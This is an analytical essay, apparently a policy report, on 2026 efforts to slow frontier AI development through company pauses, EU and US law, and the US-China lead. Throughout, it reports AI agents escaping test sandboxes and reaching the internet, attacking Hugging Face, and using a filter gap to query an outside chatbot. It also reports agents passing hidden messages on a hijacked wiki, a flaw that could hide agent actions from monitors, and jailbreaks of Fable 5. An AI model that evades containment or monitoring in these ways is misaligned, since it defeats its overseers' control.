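Given those exits, it was surprising that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps in the second half of 2026 that required them to give up time, money or secrecy. Several of the steps concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It follows pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The table relies mostly on the companies' own statements, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

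| Step | Date and length | Trigger | Scope | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | August, two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking | Latest models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Summer, several weeks; announced 31 August | Concerns about security and alignment | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments; also halted outside hacking tests | Temporary |
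| Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators | From 12 September, no end date | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack | Outside inspectors with access to staff and internal data | Continuing; METR published findings in November |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September to 1 October, 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Resumed without open internet access |
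| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour | Public release of one model | A successor, Astra 6.2, was out by late November |
| Anthropic delays its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining | Continuing; Anthropic may extend it |
| Anthropic adopts a waiting period | Announced 30 November, 14 days per model | Fear of runaway self-improvement | Use of new frontier models for capability research; safety work is exempt | Continuing; Anthropic may lengthen it |

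OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, about a third of the 73 days between discovering that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face and resuming training on 1 October. Neither pause stopped all its work, but they took substantial resources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

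A small incident triggered the September pause. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups and used the gap to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

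During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out. The agents found ways to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The researchers had given them code and hints, so the results probably overstate how easily a model would escape unaided. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided for itself that its defences were good enough to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times'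 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses refute the strongest version of the claim, that no frontier developer can pause and remain competitive. OpenAI paused twice in two months and still released new flagship models in September and again by late November. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would slow down for safety alone. A company whose software breaks into other businesses has to fix it anyway, to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. OpenAI restarted when it thought it had repaired the security flaws, which is much easier than working out how to control a superintelligence.

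Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better test because the company says no incident forced it. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", and six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on Anthropic's announcements, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but the company alone decides when the delay ends.

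Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, WSOC-TV reports. The rise is weak evidence of whether investors reward caution or what restraint costs a company. The prospectus had come out before the shares began trading, so buyers could already have taken the delay into account. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them, according to Tech Trenches.

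A company can also hold back a finished model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. This is the longest delay of all, and it presumably cost a lot of revenue. But withholding a model from customers does less to slow the race than it appears to, because the developer may still use the model to help build the next one. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which bears more directly on recursive self-improvement.

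### Whether rivals matched them

Rivals matched some of these steps. OpenAI quickly promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Anthropic began to limit its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar policy, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI's models now train on stored copies of web pages and in simulated online environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone. OpenAI's policy is milder than the cutoff he had in mind, because its systems keep the connections they need to operate.

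Both companies were reacting to similar accidents, so neither case shows that one company's example persuaded the other. OpenAI had paused training over internet access in September, before it announced the new policy, and it would probably have changed its methods whatever Anthropic did.

Other companies were slower to copy the steps that directly slow development. OpenAI published its essay on limits to superintelligence hours after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the six-week delay, but it promised neither. Google was releasing models unusually fast. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Google released Argon on about 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training. Carbon, the flagship, followed late in the month, and Neon replaced Argon on 18 November.

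Meta and SpaceXAI also kept releasing models. In the week before OpenAI announced its August pause, Meta released Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download (Hindustan Times), and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 (9to5Mac). However, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat).

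Release dates are a poor guide to how fast a company is training. A model released in October may have finished most of its training months earlier, so Google's releases don't show that it sped up because OpenAI had stopped. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and two more models on 9 November, while it was delaying the next one.

The events of 2026 cannot settle whether one company's caution slows its competitors, a question on which Bueno de Mesquita and Gan disagree. To measure how rivals responded to OpenAI's pause, a researcher would need to know what they would have done if OpenAI had kept training, which nobody can observe. The companies also do not publish monthly figures for the computing power they put into capability research.

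The companies have the same problem. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. Nobody noticed whether a rival had secretly sped up or paused too, so a secret pause earned the rival no credit.

Companies also choose when to tell the public about failures. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. Google reported the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A record based mostly on press releases is therefore likely to overstate companies' restraint and leave out some of the incidents that called for it.

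### Racing to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it to attract the same staff and customers. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

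He gives no figures for this, but the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 and of embedded evaluators in 2026 fits the theory. Voluntary practices can also make it easier to pass laws. If several large developers already let inspectors in, the others will find it harder to tell Congress that a rule requiring inspectors is unworkable.

Customers can push in the same direction when they see the benefit themselves. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises that the model took misaligned actions in only 0.09% of its safety tests and overstepped its instructions less often than Carbon. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified Google's figures. Still, a business that gives an agent access to its files has an obvious reason to buy one that stays within its instructions. It has much less reason to support a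 slower race, because it would lose out by waiting while everyone shared the reduction in risk. I therefore expect the race to the top to spread better safeguards much more readily than slower development.

Amodei admits that the theory has another difficulty. A company has more influence if it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, although the company has made many mistakes. thezvi replies that Anthropic draws others into both races at once, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei also concedes that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for staying at the front.

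A voluntary practice can weaken as more companies adopt it. Amodei and OpenAI both promised evaluators "employee-like" access, but thezvi finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. The promise may impress candidates who don't know how much access evaluators get.

### The White House Accord

The broadest voluntary agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it asks each company to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for them. Amodei considers these measures similar to the steps he had proposed for embedded evaluators.

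The Accord's main advantage is its membership. It covers Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had promised less on their own, and all signatories commit at the same time, so none has to go first. But it has no legal force or penalties, and Trump described it only as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It also does not limit the speed of development, so Gan's model predicts that it would not slow the race at all.

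An auditor could still make a later limit on the speed of AI development easier to enforce. A company that lied about its audits might break laws against deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly stopped complying would probably face nothing worse than bad publicity.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law makes it risky for competing AI companies to agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A promise by the leading developers to train fewer or weaker models could look like a deal to limit output. Companies that break the law face fines of up to $100 million, executives face up to ten years in prison,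 and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that an antitrust defence cannot rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable, and that such arguments belong in Congress. The argument for pacing is similar, since it holds that competition leads to dangerous AI. A lawyer could argue that a temporary delay for testing is different because it helps customers to trust the product, but few executives would want to be the first to try that defence in court.

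The law leaves companies free to act alone. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. For example, OpenAI now writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman was talking mainly about steps a company can take by itself, whereas the legal difficulties Amodei raised concern agreements between companies. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and joint work on safety tests carries less legal risk than a joint limit on output.

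OpenAI's latest proposal calls for laboratories to agree on capability limits and gives governments no specific role, while Anthropic's calls for a law, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's proposal is therefore more exposed to an antitrust suit, unless the government approves the agreement. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Either would reduce the legal risk of agreeing to slow down, but a company that preferred to race could still refuse to sign.

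## The record of laws already in force

No existing law has clearly slowed the development of frontier models. The European Union and some American states regulate the companies that build these models, but mostly by requiring them to assess risks, publish safety policies and report accidents. According to METR's figures, Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed after October 2025. The EU's duties already applied by then, and California's took effect three months later. Progress might have sped up even more without these laws, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

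### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) in the EU, wherever the company is based. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that a new team in Brussels will monitor Chinese developers such as DeepSeek as well as American ones. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. None of the three laws covers a Chinese developer that does no business in the EU, California or New York.

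| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies offering such models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| When it applies | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
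| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models, secure them, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
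| Can it stop a release? | Yes, in the EU | No | No |
| Can it stop a training run? | Disputed | No | No |

SB 813, another California measure, made certification voluntary in the version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Developers certified by private bodies would gain some protection from lawsuits, but a developer that preferred to race could decline certification.

The state laws mostly enforce promises that developers write for themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer chooses its own safety framework, but California can fine it for breaking that framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. The dispute was over whether the model had enough long-range autonomy to need them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this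 autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promise vague. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

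The text of the EU's code of practice goes further. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a clause that lets signatories proceed with developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Read literally, the clause requires them to stop if they find the risks unacceptable. The developer still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, as with the promises companies made in Seoul, but the AI Office, which enforces the Act for general-purpose models, can now question that judgement.

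### Whether EU law covers a model before its release

A law that applies only when a company sells a model cannot slow a race that takes place mostly inside companies. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to them.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the AI Act's duties on an advanced model begin with "the start of its large pre-training run" and end when the developer retires the model. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say current rules do not cover the testing phase, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*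 Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have not reached a consensus.

The Commission may have a way around the exclusion. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then be punishing the companies for breaching the Act's requirement to assess risk, not for the research itself.

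Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes that the Act arguably covers a finished model that a company uses only internally, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research and development. A company that used its best model only to build the next one could try to claim that exception. If a court agreed, the Act would not cover the use of AI that contributes most directly to recursive self-improvement. SB 53 is clearer because it explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but it gives California no power to stop that use.

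### What a fine costs and what a ban costs

The 3% fine is the larger of the EU's two maximums for any company with turnover above €500 million, a group that includes all the leading developers. It equals about 11 days of revenue. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and 3% of that is nearly $2 billion.

The maximum fine is a smaller share of current revenue for a company that is growing quickly, because the Act calculates it from the previous financial year's revenue. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at a little over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in September 2026. A fine in 2026 could therefore have cost OpenAI roughly $600 million at most, or about three days of revenue at the September rate.

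Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be fined. Suppose a developer skips a safeguard to launch a model a month early, which raises that month's sales by 10%. It gains about three days of revenue. If the maximum fine is 11 days of revenue and the developer sees a one-in-four chance of having to pay it in full, the expected cost is about 2.7 days, so the developer expects to profit by breaking the rule. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost, but a permanent lead over rivals would add far more to the gain. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion a year.

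Losing access to a market can cost much more. Since August, the AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that made a fifth of its sales there would lose as much as the largest fine if it lost all those sales for 55 days, and the loss would keep growing. But the Act words this power as a request, and the penalty for refusing is the same 3% fine, so a company could compare that fine with the sales it would lose by obeying.

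Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares that a company can say it has shut one model down and switched to another. A ban on sales also leaves the developer free to keep training, and the developer could move the chips that had served European customers to capability research. A lasting ban might slow the developer somewhat, because lost sales would leave it with less money for new chips.

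### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some of the requests, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. In others, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

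OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. It sent more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

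Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the EU had asked questions but had not punished anyone. This is normal for a regulator that had only just gained its powers and needs evidence that will hold up in court. But if frontier models now improve twice as fast as before, developers made as much progress in that time as they would previously have made in nearly ten months. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei calls nowhere near enough.

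Companies' reporting of incidents has also been incomplete. Both companies told the Commission about the attacks before disclosing them publicly in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report the Act required, Soares writes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

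OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in the rules when they occupied an abandoned German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to each other. This happened in the spring, but OpenAI confirmed it only on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. The company has since filed a report with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

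The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents' posts on a disused wiki fit neither category well. Yet agents also used an unauthorised message board during the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that requires reports only after measurable harm can miss the behaviour that comes before it.

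SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is even narrower. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wants lawmakers to expand them.

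American authorities are investigating under other powers. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Virkkunen says several states are also investigating. These inquiries may uncover facts or lead to penalties, but a company can keep training models while under investigation.

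### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most forceful government action came in June 2026 and did not use an AI law. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

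On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A company that already verified nationality could have kept serving its American users.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly issued the order. The government never published it, so any account of its legal basis is an informed guess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for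 semiconductors, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

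The suspension affected availability much more than development. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some researchers may have worked more slowly without the newest model, but Claude Opus 4.8 remained available. No account of the order mentions a limit on training, and Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, when it announced Fable 5's return.

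The episode shows that the American government can get a frontier model withdrawn within days, without waiting for Congress. An 18-day halt to all of a company's sales would cost more than the largest EU fine, although Anthropic lost only part of its sales because its other models stayed on the market. The threat of another suspension could therefore be a strong reason to cooperate with officials.

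But a secret order to one company is a poor way to slow a race. Anthropic says every model it tested, including older ones of its own and three from competitors, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order removed one source of a widely available ability. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Some observers still suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Because the government did not publish its reasons, neither the public nor Anthropic's competitors could tell what would trigger the next order. The controls also delayed testing abroad, as the EU waited months for access to Mythos.

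### Whether reporting laws help or reassure too much

Supporters of these laws see them as preparation for stricter ones. Amodei wants legislators to strengthen SB 53 and New York's law, which Parekh describes as his templates. An agency cannot enforce a speed limit on AI development until it has staff, legal powers and a regular supply of information, and the AI Office is acquiring all three. Developers are supposed to tell the office how they plan to improve a model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. An inspector would need much the same information to enforce a waiting period. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office presented a review of technical developments that included the automation of AI research.

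Critics reply that a weak law can make a strong one seem unnecessary. When a reporter asked about Amodei's proposals in September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Another spokesperson told Europeans they could "feel safe at home". Neither statement fits well with the Commission's admission that it learned of some incidents from newspapers. thezvi adds that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little.

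The two views are compatible, since a law can make breaches easier to notice without slowing anyone down. The danger of false comfort is greatest if lawmakers treat the number of reports as a measure of safety. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has not treated the AI Act as sufficient, since she has proposed talks with the leading laboratories about pacing.

### What Europe postponed

A rule against racing would have to last until someone finds a way to control superintelligence, and the EU has already delayed part of its AI law. An amending act known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to begin. These are systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The Omnibus moved one group of duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and another from August 2027 to August 2028, according to The National Law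 Review. The EU also shelved planned AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold companies responsible for harm.

Competition probably contributed to the delay. The EU wants to catch up with the United States and China, and AP describes it as a distant third. But the regulators were also unprepared. A document on the Council of the EU's website lists guidance still in preparation, including guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A company can hardly comply with a duty before it knows whether the duty applies, so some delay would have been sensible even without foreign competitors.

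The postponement did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which became enforceable on schedule. But those duties slow developers only a little. A rule that held back the most valuable models for years would give companies far more reason to lobby to delay it, and the EU's leaders would have to resist that lobbying while the US government accused the EU of targeting American firms.

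## What a slowdown in one country does to its rivals

The most common objection to national regulation is that China would take the lead while American developers waited. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Lawfare reports that Vice President Vance warned a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Amodei accepts a milder version of this objection. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further.

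How much room that leaves depends on the size of the lead and on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. Researchers know much more about the size of the lead than about this reliance.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

The usual way to measure how far a model trails the leaders is to find how long ago they first matched its test scores. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. Separately, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Most Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, so the four-month gap also roughly indicates how far China trails.

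The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared models only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was somewhat longer on exercises that take many steps. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about 8 months behind the frontier on its own suite of benchmarks.

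The gap between American and Chinese models varies widely by task, so a single number can't describe it well. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to upset all the estimates above by beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when AISI and CAISI tested it together, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software, The Decoder reports.

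Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker. This is the judgement of an insider who can see unreleased models that public comparisons leave out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, since Chinese companies tend to release theirs sooner.

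All the measured gaps also show how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is harder to estimate. A follower that is 8 months behind but moves at three-quarters of the leader's past speed would need nearly 11 months.

### Copying and theft

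A follower can learn from a leader mainly through distillation and theft. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Thieves can take a model's weights or the methods that produced it. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal.

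Chinese developers can also use legal channels. They can read published research, or wait a few months and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the first American buyers paid. ChinaTalk calls the whole pattern "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

The best-known estimate of this dependence comes from IFP. It estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Based on distillation experiments, including DeepSeek's, IFP estimates that copying shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures.

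The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the first number. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The AI Futures Project has put the American advantage at about five times. On the same scale, that gives a lead of only 7.5 months before any copying, which leaves distillation with almost nothing to explain. (IFP compares companies and the AI Futures Project compares countries, so both ratios could be right, but only one can be the right input.)

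Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate copying from skill. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*. Yet Fable was on public sale for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out, because the government had suspended it for most of June. Copying Fable could have refined K3 late in its training but is unlikely to account for most of what K3 can do. Moonshot may also have copied older American models, as Kratsios's broader accusation implies.

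Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. ChinaTalk agrees about the innovations but argues that American ones far outnumber them. A company with more chips can also run more experiments. MTS Live's *America First* argues that the United States could slow everyone by slowing itself, but acknowledges that this is speculation and that nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model derives from American ones.

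A better test of how much copying matters may be under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that copiers collect 90–99% less data than before. If copying matters as much as IFP thinks and these defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow over the next year. The defences may not hold, because resellers give Chinese users access through foreign proxies, and a developer can still see the code that Claude writes and the tools it uses, even without the reasoning.

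### How long a slower leader stays ahead

Suppose that American developers lead by 8 months, that both countries have been advancing at the same pace, and that a law cuts the Americans to half speed. If the Chinese carry on as before, they gain half a month every month and draw level after 16 months. But if half their pace depends on the American pace, they slow to three-quarters speed. They then gain only a quarter of a month every month, and need 32 months. In general,

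time to draw level = L / ((1 − v)(1 − d))

where L is the lead in months, v is the leader's new speed as a fraction of the old one, and d is the share of the follower's pace that depends on the leader's. With the leader at half speed, the times in months are:

| American lead | Independent follower | A quarter of its pace depends on the leader | Half depends on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 16 | 24 |
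| 8 months | 16 | 21 | 32 |
| 12 months | 24 | 32 | 48 |

The calculation assumes that both speeds stay constant after the law takes effect and that the dependence doesn't change as the gap closes. It also assumes that China doesn't respond by spending more or buying more chips, which is doubtful if Chinese leaders see a chance to overtake.

IFP's estimate fits the last column if we also assume that copying always closes half the gap between what China could build alone and what America has built. Chinese models would then be midway between the two, and half their pace would come from China's own progress and half from America's. But China can't overtake American models by copying them. It would catch up only when it could have done so alone, so the lead that limits an American slowdown is the one America would have if China didn't copy. That lead is 16 months in the example with an 8-month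 lead, and 13 months on IFP's figures.

The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would use up most or all of the American lead. So would Lifland and colleagues' example cap of 5%, which adds 15 months in Gan's model. Gan's best common rule adds 51 months, longer than any estimate of that lead. A national law alone could therefore provide a useful delay, but if finding a way to control superintelligence takes several years, China would also have to slow down.

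By the same reasoning, stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models would leave Chinese models further behind for now, but would not delay the date when China catches up, because copying would no longer help by then. It would also stop an American slowdown from slowing China.

The effect on the American lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept building at full speed but held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or grow in that case, but delaying releases does little about recursive self-improvement. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, though less than one might expect. On IFP's scale, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months.

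### Export controls as a test

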